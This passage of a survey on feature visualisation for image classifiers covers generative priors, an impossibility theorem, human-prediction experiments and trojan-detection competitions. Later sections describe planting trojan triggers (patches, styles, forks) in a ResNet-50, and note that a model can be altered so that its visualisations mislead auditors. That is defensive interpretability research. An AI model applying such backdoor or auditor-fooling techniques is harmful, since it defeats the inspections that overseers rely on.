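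On a single high-end graphics processor, EnergyDPS took 96 seconds to generate an image, compared with 48 for MACO and 217 for DiffExplainer. Searching ImageNet for the photographs that most strongly activate a feature took 4,252 seconds, although one pass through the collection could serve every feature. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EnergyDPS is slow and needs more memory than direct optimisation, and that a prior of natural images may favour plausible-looking explanations and miss unnatural-looking evidence that the model uses.

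### The classifier's knowledge or the generator's

Tests with a known answer give one reason to trust a strong generator. DGN-AM produced shuffled objects for a classifier that had learned shuffled objects. Pennisi and colleagues trained an age classifier on faces in which each age group came from one ethnic group, and DiffExplainer's images revealed this planted link between age and ethnicity. There is also a theoretical reason. In the tilted distribution, the ratio q_β(x)/p(x) depends on the image only through its activation, so the classifier alone determines which of the generator's images become more common.

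But that ratio applies to whole images, and people look at parts. Suppose x₁ measures how much of a bee is in a picture and x₂ how much of a flower. In photographs, both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A unit responds to x₁ and ignores x₂. Tilting with β = 3 raises the average of x₁ to 3, but it also raises the average of x₂ to 2.4, so the images fill with flowers that have no effect on the unit. A viewer could wrongly conclude that the unit responds to flowers, and comparing the images with those from the unsteered generator wouldn't reveal the mistake, because those contain fewer flowers. Searching for the most probable point under the same prior, instead of sampling, also gives (3, 2.4). With a plain squared-norm penalty, the search gives (3, 0), which adds no flowers.

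A strong prior thus gives up the advantage that Olah and colleagues claimed for optimisation over real photographs. They argued that optimised images leave out whatever merely accompanies the cause of a neuron's activation. Nguyen and colleagues wrote that if an optimised image of a lawn mower contains grass, it is more likely that the neuron responds to grass. This inference is sound for a weak prior, but a generator trained on few images of lawn mowers without lawns may add the grass itself. The flowers that DiffExplainer generated for "bee" are better evidence that the classifier responds to flowers, because they appeared without a bee.

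Activation also leaves much of an image undetermined. Zhou and colleagues steered a diffusion model with one DINOv3 feature and a text about a great white shark. As they strengthened the text's influence, the content of the images changed markedly while the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. Without a text, the generator's training data fills in the rest. When Zhou and colleagues replaced their ImageNet diffusion model with one trained only on faces, image quality fell. They advise interpreting every explanation relative to the prior behind it.

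When the activation is high, the main subject of a generated image probably reflects the classifier, but its setting, composition and fine detail may come from either network. An analyst can test whether the classifier responds to a particular detail by editing it, for example by painting over the flowers, running the classifier again and seeing whether the score for "bee" falls.

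## Whether a maximum predicts behaviour on ordinary images

Activation maximisation searches for an input with the highest possible score, but people use classifiers on photographs that score anywhere from low to high. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) argue in *Don't trust your eyes* that an optimised image can't by itself provide an understanding of an unknown network. Someone who understands a function, such as a class score, should be able to predict its value for inputs they have not tried, but the function's maximum barely constrains its other values.

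### Turning understanding into prediction

To make the argument precise, Geirhos and colleagues consider images with d pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and a function f that gives every image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly and finds the lowest point as well as the highest:

Φ(f) = (x_min, x_max, f_min, f_max)

Here x_min and x_max are the two images, and f_min and f_max are their activations. This assumption favours the method, because real gradient ascent may stop at a lower peak.

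The analyst uses these four pieces of information to guess the whole function. A decoder D is any rule for making the guess, whether it is a formula or the judgement of a person looking at the images. Its error is the largest gap between the guess and the truth for any image:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ = maxₓ |f(x) − D(Φ(f))(x)|

Geirhos and colleagues ask whether a decoder can predict f(x) exactly, predict it within a chosen error, or at least tell whether it is closer to f_max or f_min. They acknowledge that "understanding" has no agreed definition. The proof doesn't affect analysts who only want an example of something that excites a unit, because the search gives them one. But researchers have often wanted more, as when Erhan and colleagues hoped such images would help people understand the functions a network learns.

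One decoder works to a limited extent for every function. It ignores the images and always guesses the midpoint between the two extreme activations. Proposition 1 states that its error is never more than half the range:

‖f − D(Φ(f))‖∞ ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

If activations run from 0 to 1, for instance, a guess of 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. Theorem 1 states that no decoder can guarantee anything better. Let G be the set of all functions, or one of several narrower sets, such as all neural networks. For every decoder D and every f in G, there is another function f′ in G with Φ(f′) = Φ(f) and

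‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′_max − f′_min)/2

For every function, there is a function with the same two images and the same two activations on which the decoder's largest error is at least half the range.

The proof needs only two functions of a single pixel x. Let f₁ stay at 0 until x = 0.5 and then rise linearly to 1 at x = 1. Let f₂ rise linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and stay there. Both have a minimum of 0 at x = 0 and a maximum of 1 at x = 1, and a slight slope on the flat parts would make these the only extremes. At x = 0.5, f₁ is 0 and f₂ is 1, so any guess is wrong by at least 0.5 for one of them. The same pair proves Theorem 2, which says that the analyst can't reliably tell which extreme f(x) is closer to.

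Additional knowledge about f rarely helps, as the results for ten classes of function show.

| What the analyst knows about f | Can they predict f(x), exactly or within a chosen error? | Can they tell which extreme f(x) is closer to? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It is a neural network | No | No |
| It is a network trained to minimise average loss | No | No |
| It changes at a limited rate L (Lipschitz) | No | Only for small L |
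| It consists of linear pieces (piecewise affine) | No | No |
| It only rises or only falls (monotonic) | No | No |
| It never rises above a straight line between two of its points (convex) | No | No |
| It is a weighted sum plus a constant (affine), with two or more inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

Only constant functions and affine functions of one input pass in full. For convex functions, the error that no decoder can rule out falls from a half to a quarter of the range, which is still too large for accurate prediction. A "no" in the table means that nearly every function in the class has a lookalike that the analyst can't rule out, although the affine class has more exceptions than the others.

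### Two functions with the same extremes

Affine functions are the simplest case in which the images fail. Let a and b be two pixel values between 0 and 1, and let

f = 0.9a + 0.1b and g = 0.1a + 0.9b

Both functions have their minimum, 0, at (0, 0) and their maximum, 1, at (1, 1), but at (1, 0), f is 0.9 and g is 0.1. An analyst who sees only the extremes can't tell whether this image activates the unit strongly or weakly, because the extremes determine the sum of the two weights but not each weight. In their proof for two pixels, Geirhos and colleagues list functions with their minimum at (0, 0) among those that an analyst can recover exactly. The example shows that this is a mistake, and correcting it strengthens their conclusion.

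Suppose f is a classifier's score for an old class before an update and g is its score afterwards. The optimised image and its score are the same for both versions, although the response to (1, 0) has fallen sharply. An update can also change the optimised image completely while barely changing the activations. For inputs (a, b) on the unit circle, the larger of 1.01a and b has its maximum at (1, 0), while the larger of a and 1.01b has its maximum at (0, 1). If an update changes a unit from the first function to the second, no activation on the circle changes by more than 0.01.

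Part of the trouble with f and g comes from limiting each pixel separately, because the best image then depends only on the sign of each weight, as with the four-pixel cat. If the analyst instead fixes the norm of the image at 1, the best image is (0.994, 0.110) for f and (0.110, 0.994) for g, so the analyst can use the images to tell the functions apart. Geirhos and colleagues make a similar point about affine functions, adding that a regulariser could make them predictable even when pixel values are bounded.

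For a deep network, a different limit or penalty changes which image the search returns but doesn't remove the problem. If the network's activation for one photograph rose from 0.1 to just below the maximum, and everything else stayed the same, the images that maximise and minimise the activation would not change.

A limit on how fast f can change does provide a guarantee close to the optimised image. A function has Lipschitz constant L if changing every pixel by at most δ changes the activation by at most Lδ. For an image x whose pixels all lie within δ of those of x_max, this means that

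f(x) ≥ f_max − Lδ

If activations run from 0 to 1, L must be at least 1, so the analyst can be sure that f(x) is closer to the maximum than to the minimum only if every pixel is within 0.5 of the optimised image. Few photographs are that close. The table's exception for small L rests on an analysis of one-pixel inputs and doesn't extend to images. Both f and g have L = 1, the smallest possible value, yet at (1, 0) one is near its maximum and the other near its minimum. Adversarial training tends to lower L, but that alone doesn't make an optimised image a guide to ordinary photographs.

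### Whether trained networks have such lookalikes

Theorem 1 is a worst-case result. It guarantees that a lookalike exists, but not that training would ever produce it. The table includes trained networks only in a weak sense. For each lookalike, Geirhos and colleagues construct a source of training data, with uniformly random images and labels that follow the function's values, on which that function has the lowest average loss. An analyst who knows that a classifier learned from ImageNet photographs knows far more than the theorem assumes.

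Geirhos and colleagues reply that their lookalikes are simple functions, not contrived ones that training could never reach. Nobody knows how often training on real data produces such lookalikes, because no theory describes in enough detail which functions training finds. But someone with access to a model can deliberately alter it so that its visualisations mislead while its behaviour on natural images hardly changes.

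The theorem also uses a strict measure of error. The difference between f and g is 0.8(a − b), which is large only when the two pixels differ greatly. If they never differed by more than 0.1 in a photograph, f and g would never differ by more than 0.08 on one. A decoder can therefore fail the theorem's test because of images that no camera would produce. But this doesn't make prediction reliable in general, since small differences between neighbouring pixels, such as those that form whiskers, may distinguish one class from another.

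Other knowledge about a unit can help someone predict behaviour that its maximum doesn't determine. For example, someone who knows that a unit is the "bell pepper" output of an accurate classifier can predict its response to most photographs without seeing an optimised image. So correct predictions by someone who has both the label and the image don't prove that the image helped.

In experiments, people who see optimised images do better than chance at predicting which of two photographs excites a unit more. Geirhos and colleagues see no contradiction, because an observer can be right about a particular unit, but for every such unit, they argue, there is a lookalike about which the same observer would be wrong. This is true, but it matters in practice only if networks contain such lookalikes. How often they do has to be measured by experiment, because a proof about all possible functions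 can't establish it.

The theory suggests that simpler units should be easier to interpret. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, the ImageNet classifier also known as GoogLeNet. Earlier experiments had measured how well people could interpret these units. Starting from photographs that excited a unit strongly, they ran gradient ascent and measured the angle between successive gradients, which is zero for a linear unit. Units with smaller angles at the start of the run tended to be easier to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The correlation was weaker when they included all 512 steps. How far the search strayed from a straight line had almost no correlation with interpretability (0.02). Geirhos and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

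### Comparing activations inside a network

Geirhos and colleagues also checked whether an unaltered network processes optimised images the same way as photographs. They used the class outputs of Inception-V1 because the labels show what each output should respond to. If an optimised image for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should excite roughly the same internal units as photographs of cats.

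For any two images, they recorded all the activations in a layer and computed Spearman's rank correlation. This measure ranks the activations for each image from lowest to highest and compares the rankings. For example, the lists (0.1, 2, 7) and (1, 3, 50) have a correlation of 1 because their values are in the same order. Unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0.

A raw correlation is hard to interpret, because any two photographs have some activations in common. Geirhos and colleagues therefore placed the results on a scale set by photographs:

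similarity = (r_opt − r_diff) / (r_same − r_diff)

Here r_opt is the average correlation between an optimised image and photographs of its class, r_same is the average for two photographs of the same class, and r_diff is the average for two photographs of different classes. If these were 0.21, 0.30 and 0.20, the similarity would be (0.21 − 0.20)/(0.30 − 0.20) = 0.1. A value of 1 means the optimised image matches photographs of its class as well as they match each other, and a value of 0 means it matches them no better than photographs of another class do.

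They picked ten classes at random, made ten images for each using the method of Olah and colleagues, and left out photographs that the network misclassified. Comparing every pair of photographs from different classes across all 138 layers and sub-layers would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they used a sample of the pairs. They also smoothed the results across neighbouring layers.

The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network, where photographs of a class were about as similar to its optimised images as to photographs of unrelated classes. The similarity rose in the last third. Two other measures of correlation showed the same pattern.

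The objective helps to explain this pattern. The search rewards a high class score, which many combinations of earlier activations can produce. Early layers respond mostly to edges, colours and textures, and in an optimised image these can be quite unlike those in photographs. The layers just before the class score are more constrained because their activations have to add up to a high value. Geirhos and colleagues point out that similar activations in these late layers don't prove that the network arrived at them in the same way. They accept that low-level features may differ, but expect a good visualisation to match photographs in the middle layers, which respond to parts of objects.

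The arrangement of features in the image may also lower the similarity, because the check compares activations position by position. In the largest layer, the 802,816 values correspond to 64 channels at 112 by 112 positions. An optimised image with cats' eyes scattered everywhere would match photographs poorly even if it excited the same eye detectors. The scale allows for some of this effect, because photographs of a class also differ in layout, but optimised images often repeat features far more than photographs do.

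Optimised images are also unlike anything in the training data, which could explain the result without any fault specific to the method. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the scale with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet but is harder for classifiers, and NINCO contains only objects from outside those classes. In both, photographs of the same class were still much more similar to each other than optimised images were to ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. An unfamiliar subject alone therefore doesn't explain the result. But both collections contain only photographs, so the test doesn't rule out that the network would treat any synthetic image this way.

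Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment supports this for one method, one network and ten classes, and they note that other networks might give different results. An explanation could also pass the check and still be wrong. For example, if a unit responds only to grass, an optimised image of a realistic cow on grass could pass but lead a reader to think that the unit detects cows.

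### Newer methods and the same check

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applied a version of the check to a method that starts from a photograph. With x₀ for the photograph, h for the activations in an early layer and τ for a random crop with noise, the method maximises

s(τ(x)) − λ‖h(τ(x)) − h(τ(x₀))‖

The penalty keeps the network's early activations close to those for the original photograph, while the search exaggerates whatever raises the score. The check used a different correlation measure, averaged over pairs of images and layers. Ordinary visualisations again scored poorly, but the accentuated images correlated more strongly with photographs of their class than those photographs did with each other. Without the penalty, the results moved towards those of ordinary visualisations. With a very strong penalty, the images matched photographs well in early layers but less well in later ones.

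Exaggerating what photographs of a class have in common can make an image correlate more highly with them than they do with each other, without making it more natural than a photograph. Suppose a photograph's activations are the sum of a pattern common to its class and an unrelated pattern of its own, both equally strong. Two photographs of the class then have a correlation of 0.5. Doubling the common pattern in one of them raises the correlation to 0.63. The similarity between photographs is therefore not the upper limit that Geirhos and colleagues had supposed. Starting from a photograph and staying close to its activations in early layers also makes high similarity in those layers easier to achieve.

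An accentuated image can still mislead. Raising the "school bus" score of an iguana photograph changed the image substantially, even though the network had associated nothing about the iguana with a bus. *Feature Accentuation* therefore adds an attribution map to show which parts of the original photograph mattered, and warns that realistic images are not necessarily good explanations.

Görgün and colleagues did not run the check on VITAL, but they compared how a ResNet-50 represents different images in the layer just before its class scores. In a two-dimensional plot, photographs of five dog breeds formed five separate clusters. Images made with the Fourier method gathered at a single point away from all the photographs, while VITAL's images fell near the centres of the correct clusters. DeepInversion's images also fell in the correct clusters, although people could hardly recognise a dog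 in them. So a network can represent an image much as it represents photographs even when the image doesn't look like a photograph to people.

The plot compresses many dimensions into two, so its distances are only a rough guide. Because VITAL matches activations directly, passing the check would mostly confirm that the optimisation had worked. Stronger evidence would come from behaviour the method had not optimised, such as the network's response to new photographs with and without the features shown in the optimised image.

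Replacing the single maximum with a distribution, as Zhou and colleagues propose, avoids the theorem in principle. Rearranging their formula for the tilted distribution gives

s(x) = [log(q_β(x)/p(x)) + log Z]/β

Anyone who knew q_β and p exactly for some β above 0 could calculate the activation of every plausible image, up to a constant. A viewer who sees only four samples has far less information and may not be able to predict the activation of a new photograph.

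### Forming hypotheses and testing them

Geirhos and colleagues recommend feature visualisation for exploratory use, where an analyst looks at optimised images to form a hypothesis about what a unit responds to. They do not recommend it for confirmatory use, where the images are treated as evidence that the hypothesis is correct. The theorem rules out guarantees based on the images alone, but a hypothesis needs no guarantee if the analyst then tests it. *Feature Visualization* itself says that the method will never be enough without other tools.

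For f and g, the optimised image (1, 1) suggests that both pixels excite the unit. Running the network on just two more images, (1, 0) and (0, 1), shows how much each pixel contributes. For a real classifier, the analyst could compare the scores of photographs with and without the suspected feature, keeping them otherwise as similar as possible. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues did something similar with car-free photographs when their optimised image for "car" contained roads.

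The test photographs should cover ordinary scores as well as extreme ones. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which optimises stimuli for a model of brain responses, warns against inferring what a brain region encodes from patterns more extreme than any natural stimulus. Photographs with the highest activations are also an incomplete test, because two functions can have the same ten highest points and still behave differently close to them. Geirhos and colleagues note that an adversary can also manipulate which photographs score highest. They advise regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on feature visualisation for models they did not train.

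Testing a maximum against ordinary images is harder after the classifier is updated, when the old training data may be gone. Suppose the optimised image for the digit 0 showed a closed ring before the update and shows only fragments afterwards. This suggests that the classifier no longer detects the ring, but the search may have reached a different local maximum. To find out, the analyst has to run both versions of the classifier on handwritten zeros from another source, such as a public collection.

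## What viewers learn from the images about classes and shortcuts

Analysts look at images to form hypotheses about a classifier that they can then test, but a single image may show only part of what a unit responds to. ImageNet's "grocery store" photographs, for example, include shopfronts seen from the car park, cashiers and rows of fruit. Optimising an image for the highest "grocery store" score may produce one of these scenes or a jumble of fragments from several.

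### A separate image for each kind of photograph

In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) suspected that the image is jumbled because the usual search does not specify which kind of photograph to draw, so different areas develop in different directions. Their method gives each kind its own starting image. For a class with about 1,300 training photographs, the method works as follows.

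1. Run every photograph through the classifier, a version of CaffeNet, and record the 4,096 activations in its last hidden layer.
2. Compress each list of activations to 50 numbers, and then to a position on a flat map where photographs with similar activations lie close together.
3. Divide the map into ten clusters.
4. For each cluster, average the 15 photographs nearest its centre, pixel by pixel.
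5. Start an ordinary search from each of the ten blurry averages.

For "bell pepper", the searches produced a single red pepper on a white background, groups of red peppers, yellow peppers, and green peppers on the plant. For "bow tie", they produced ties on their own, on people and on cats. The classifier rated some of the "grocery store" images more likely to be "custard apple" or "fig" than "grocery store". This fits the training data, in which many photographs labelled "grocery store" show mostly fruit.

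To check whether the search simply sharpens the average image it starts from, Nguyen and colleagues started searches from blends of two photographs, such as a close-up of ostrich heads against the sky and a distant view of ostriches on a plain. The searches usually ended at one scene or the other, often with a different number of ostriches. So the search changed the birds but kept the general layout and colours.

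Searches that started from photographs of stuffed peppers produced images of whole peppers. The classifier may ignore the stuffing, or whole peppers may be so common in the training data that searches lead to them from almost any starting image. An analyst could test these explanations by comparing the classifier's scores for peppers with and without stuffing. The method also needs training photographs. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, so ten different images don't show that the classifier distinguishes ten kinds of pepper.

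### Rewarding differences between images

The reward for differences that Olah and colleagues used on the unit that turned out to respond to fur needs no photographs. A simple version for two images subtracts a penalty for similarity and maximises

s(x₁) + s(x₂) − λ cos(x₁, x₂)

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with nothing in common. Take images (a, b) on the unit circle and a unit whose activation is the larger of 2a and 1.5b. Two copies of its best image, (1, 0), earn 4 − λ. The pair (1, 0) and (0, 1) earns 3.5, so any λ above 0.5 makes this more informative pair the better choice.

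The same penalty can create meaningless differences. Suppose the activation is just 2a, so the unit ignores b. With λ = 2, the best pair is (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87). The images differ only in b, and each has an activation of 1 instead of the possible 2. A viewer could easily conclude that the unit responds to two patterns. Printing the activation beside each image would help, because a sharp drop shows how much the search lowered the activation to make the images differ.

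Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that nobody knows how different the images should be, or which measure of difference to use. They also describe getting variety by activating two units at once. Maximising "candle" together with "castle" gave a castle on fire, and "candle" with "piano" gave a candle on a piano.

### Varied classes and mixed units

Viewers know that the shopfront and the rows of fruit belong together because the class output has a label, which hidden units lack. When Nguyen and colleagues applied their clustering method to a unit in one of CaffeNet's later layers, the image looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the unit most strongly showed turtles and divers, but also whales and sharks.

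The images suggest that the unit may detect "something underwater", responding to one thing that occurs in varied photographs, much as a class output does. But the unit may also respond separately to turtles, divers and sharks, and later layers may combine it with other units to tell them apart. Nguyen and colleagues tried two attribution methods on such units, but neither showed which explanation is correct.

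Photographs that show turtles and water separately could help determine which of them the unit detects. If it detects underwater scenes, it should respond to empty blue water but not to a turtle on a beach, whereas if it detects turtles themselves, it should respond to the turtle on the beach. The optimised images may look alike in both cases, especially when the search starts from an average of underwater photographs.

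A search can also miss some of the things a unit responds to. For another unit, searches starting from images of a white photocopier and a truck both produced an image of a yellow dog. Agreement between searches is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to only one thing.

### Differences between restarts

Even identical settings can give different images. In the doctoral thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, Carloni (2025) ran the search six times from the same starting noise for each of several ImageNet classes and got varied results. Carloni treats this as useful because each run may show another side of the class. Using a larger image had a similar effect. At 768 by 768 pixels and 10,000 steps, the picture for "lemon" contained whole fruits and cut slices, both near and far away.

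Stuart Bladon and Brinnae Bent recommend choosing representative images by inspection rather than by highest activation. In *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, they used a model that predicts brain responses to search for images that would excite the fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. All five restarts produced images with facial features, but the one with the highest predicted activation was not clearly the most face-like.

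Picking the best image works for illustration but is risky as evidence. A researcher who expects a face and picks the most face-like image will make the result look stronger than it is. In the paper's figure, the researchers replaced one of the five images for this region with the clearest face they had obtained, which they disclose in the caption. Showing the image from every restart, with its activation, avoids the problem.

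Variation between restarts also affects comparisons of a network before and after an update. If six runs on one network give six different pictures of an old class, a difference between one picture from each version may not be due to the update. The analyst needs several pictures from each version, and the two sets should differ more from each other than the pictures within each set do.

### Arms, fences and missing birds

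Some optimised images contain things that are not part of the class, like the arms on the dumbbells in *Inceptionism*. Carloni found more examples in Inception-V3, another ImageNet classifier. The images for "llama" and "zebra" contained patterns like wire mesh and wooden slats, probably because many photographs of these animals are taken in zoos. Images of hammers, nails and screws also showed fingers and hands, and images of plates showed forks, knives and glasses.

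Carloni warns that such images cannot prove what a unit has learned. If the constraints on the search didn't introduce the fence in the "llama" image, its presence suggests that fences raise the "llama" score, but doesn't show by how much. The same image can maximise two scores with very different weights, so a classifier that mostly detects llamas and one that mostly detects fences could give the same picture.

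In their survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe a search for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches and trees without any birds. The image generator had learned from ImageNet, which contains many birds, so it probably could draw them. The researchers then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with editing software. The caption still mentioned a bird. The optimised images had suggested which photograph to edit, and the result showed that the network could make this mistake on an almost natural image.

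Researchers took the same approach with a network that recognises activities in videos. Videos optimised for an activity such as basketball looked like unrelated frames, which suggested that the network ignored the order of events. They confirmed this by shuffling the frames of real videos, which left the network's top predictions much the same.

The fence could be painted out of llama photographs in the same way. Painting out an equal area of grass as a control would show how much of any fall in the score comes from the editing itself. Photographs of empty enclosures and of other animals behind fences would show whether the fence ever changes the answer. A small effect on the score would hardly matter to someone using the classifier if it caused no wrong answers, but it would matter if the classifier labelled many goats behind fences as llamas.

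Optimised images can also expose faults in the software around a network. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bug that swaps the colour channels of every photograph before it reaches the classifier. The classifier's accuracy may look normal because it learns from the swapped colours, and a heat map doesn't reveal the bug because it only marks locations. But the optimised images come out in the wrong colours, which a viewer notices at once.

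These examples all depend on the viewer knowing what a llama or a bird looks like. Carloni tried the method on chest X-rays, using a network that classified patients as male or female. Retraining all the network's layers instead of just the last one raised its accuracy from 79.8 to 95.8 per cent, but the images became more abstract and revealed nothing about how it distinguished male from female patients. Adding penalties based on the symmetry, brightness, noise and frequencies of real X-rays didn't help. Here too, the network may use a shortcut that isn't visible in the images.

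### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Researchers chose these examples from cases where the image had been helpful. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, measured how much people learn from such images in general. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly excited a channel of Inception-V1 and nine that excited it very little, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. One photograph came from the top of the channel's range and the other from the bottom, which made the task as easy as possible. Participants who guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time.

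Ten people took part in the first experiment. They chose correctly 82 per cent of the time when their reference images were optimised using the method of Olah and colleagues. With real photographs as references, they chose correctly 92 per cent of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. Their accuracy was close to chance without any references.

Lucky guesses inflate these figures. If people know the answer in a share k of trials and guess in the rest, then

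k = (p − g)/(1 − g)

where p is the share of correct answers and g is the chance level. This simple model gives 64 per cent for the optimised images and 84 per cent for the photographs.

A second experiment, with 23 people, varied the number of reference images. When people saw only one strongly exciting image, they were correct about 65 per cent of the time if it was optimised and 73 per cent if it was a photograph. Corrected for guessing, these figures are 30 and 46 per cent. Papers often show just one optimised image per unit, so the single-image result may better reflect what their readers learn. People with experience of such networks did no better than beginners. People did slightly better on channels that experts had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones, but the difference was not significant.

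Photographs have an advantage in this task because the test images are photographs too. A viewer can match a dog with a dog without knowing whether the unit responds to the ears, the fur or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair because explanations mainly need to cover how units behave on natural images. This is a good argument if the goal is to predict activations, but the task doesn't test the claim that optimised images are better at isolating causes.

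Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test that claim. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants chose the copy that they thought excited the unit more, and chance was again 50 per cent. The researchers recruited 323 people through a website for paid online tasks and analysed the responses of 50 reliable participants for each of five kinds of reference. The two lead researchers also took the test.

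Optimised images helped people a little, but no more than the alternatives did. They were right 68 per cent of the time with optimised images and 66 to 67 per cent with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important spot. Without reference images, people were still right 60 per cent of the time, probably because covering the main object in a photograph usually matters more than covering the sky. Simply choosing the copy with the main object uncovered was right 63 per cent of the time.

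This is fairly strong evidence that optimised images don't give viewers a special insight into causes, at least for Inception-V1. The images might still help viewers make finer distinctions. A large square may cover both a dog's eye and the surrounding fur, so the task can't show whether an optimised image helped someone tell which of the two mattered.

| Task and references | Optimised images (% correct) | Photographs (% correct) | No references (% correct) |
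|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more exciting photograph, 18 references, 10 people | 82 | 92 | Close to 50 |
| Same task, 18 references, 23 people | 72 | 91 | Not tested |
| Same task, one reference, 23 people | About 65 | 73 | Not tested |
| Choose the less harmful covering, nine references | 68 | 66 | 60 |

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to understand, which they might be because they have more units to divide their features among. It repeated the choice between two photographs with more than 1,900 people, nine networks and 767 units. The networks had between 6.8 and 89 million weights, and some had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million.

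People scored around 80 per cent for all nine networks when they had photographs as references. None was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), which was almost a decade old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Photographs helped more than optimised images for every network on which the researchers tried both. They made no optimised images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to do so.

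The comparison included a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Its optimised images were significantly more helpful than those of an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less helpful than photographs. The improvement is consistent with the clearer pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained.

The most important result came from a small change to the task. In the standard version, people chose between the photographs in ImageNet that activated a unit most and least. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, with the more activating one still at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. The accuracy of people who saw optimised images fell almost to chance, and people who saw photographs instead also did much worse.

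In a collection of 1.2 million photographs, about 12,000 lie above the 99th percentile. So for typical units of these two networks, the optimised images helped people recognise the few most extreme photographs but not the thousands just below them. Geirhos and colleagues' impossibility theorem allows for such failures in principle, and they occurred in this experiment in networks that nobody had tampered with.

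One possible explanation is that the less extreme photographs activate the unit for a different reason. A separate cluster of very high activations would suggest this, but the researchers looked for one and found that the activations tapered off smoothly. This makes the explanation less likely, although a unit can respond to several things without showing separate peaks.

### Faults planted in a classifier

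People who know which photographs activate a unit may still be unable to find a fault in the classifier. To test this, researchers can plant a fault, so that they know the right answer. Such a fault, called a trojan, makes the network give a specific wrong answer when the input contains a specific trigger. *What Do You See?* (2020) used 36 image classifiers with trojans to test seven explanation methods.

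Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 trojans in a ResNet-50 by retraining it on partly altered data. They used three kinds of trigger:

- Patches, such as a smiley face pasted into the photograph. The classifier then labelled 95.8 per cent of the altered test photographs "bullfrog".
- Styles, such as giving the whole photograph the texture of elephant skin, which always produced the answer "ice cream".
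- Natural objects, such as a fork. The classifier labelled 30.8 per cent of the photographs with a fork "cicada".

The classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard test would hardly have revealed the trojans. Examining photographs that strongly activate a unit would not have revealed them either, unless the analyst's collection already contained the triggers.

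The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods on photographs containing a patch trigger. Most of the maps were little or no better than a simple edge detector at locating the patch, even though it was in plain view. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, reports a similar limit in user tests, where attribution maps helped people identify biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones.

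Casper and colleagues then compared methods that build images from scratch. Four of the seven existing methods were forms of activation maximisation. Each maximised either the score of the trojan's target class or the activations of the hidden units that contributed most to that score, and represented the image either as a sum of waves or as the output of a small network. The best method on average instead used an image generator to make a patch that pushed the classifier towards the target class when pasted into other photographs.

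For each trojan, 100 people looked at ten images from a method and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would give 12.5 per cent. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that the best score in this first round was 49 per cent. Correcting for guessing reduces it to 42 per cent.

### Why the class score can hide a planted fault

The 2024 competition asked entrants to beat that score with new methods and to find four secret triggers in the same classifier. One entry, Prototype Generation, used activation maximisation with very weak constraints and a reward for diversity. Its developers, Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, noticed that maximising the class score tended to bring out the ordinary features of a class and obscure the trigger.

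For example, suppose the "cicada" score is 5 times the amount of insect plus 2 times the amount of fork. Among images with norm 1, the highest-scoring one has 0.93 of insect and 0.37 of fork. The fork is faint, and a viewer who expects an insect may overlook it. But a photograph with a fork and no insect gets 2 points towards "cicada", which may be enough for the classifier to mislabel it.

Tagade and Rumbelow switched to an objective based on cosine similarity, but the ordinary features still dominated many of their images. They correctly guessed three of the four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot and a chair) and mistook the fourth, a potted plant, for a Christmas tree.

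Two entries identified all four. One trained an image generator to produce patches that changed the classifier's answer without resembling the target class. In the example, this removes the insect and leaves the fork. That entry also set a new record with the human viewers. The other entry, TextCAVs, produced words instead of pictures by measuring how sensitive each class was to a long list of concepts. Both compared the altered classifier with a clean network to find what only the altered one associated with the target class. An outside auditor may not have a clean version, but someone who saved a copy of the classifier before updating it has one.

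Across both rounds, several methods helped people identify the patch and natural-object triggers, but the style triggers remained difficult. The competition report suggests that current methods may not depict styles well, or that viewers may not recognise them among the options.

Later competitions have moved beyond images. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a competition run by the European Space Agency, in which teams had to identify triggers hidden in networks that forecast several measurements over time. It also lists a related 2023 contest to find 1,000 triggers in a single language model.

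### Uses that the tests don't measure

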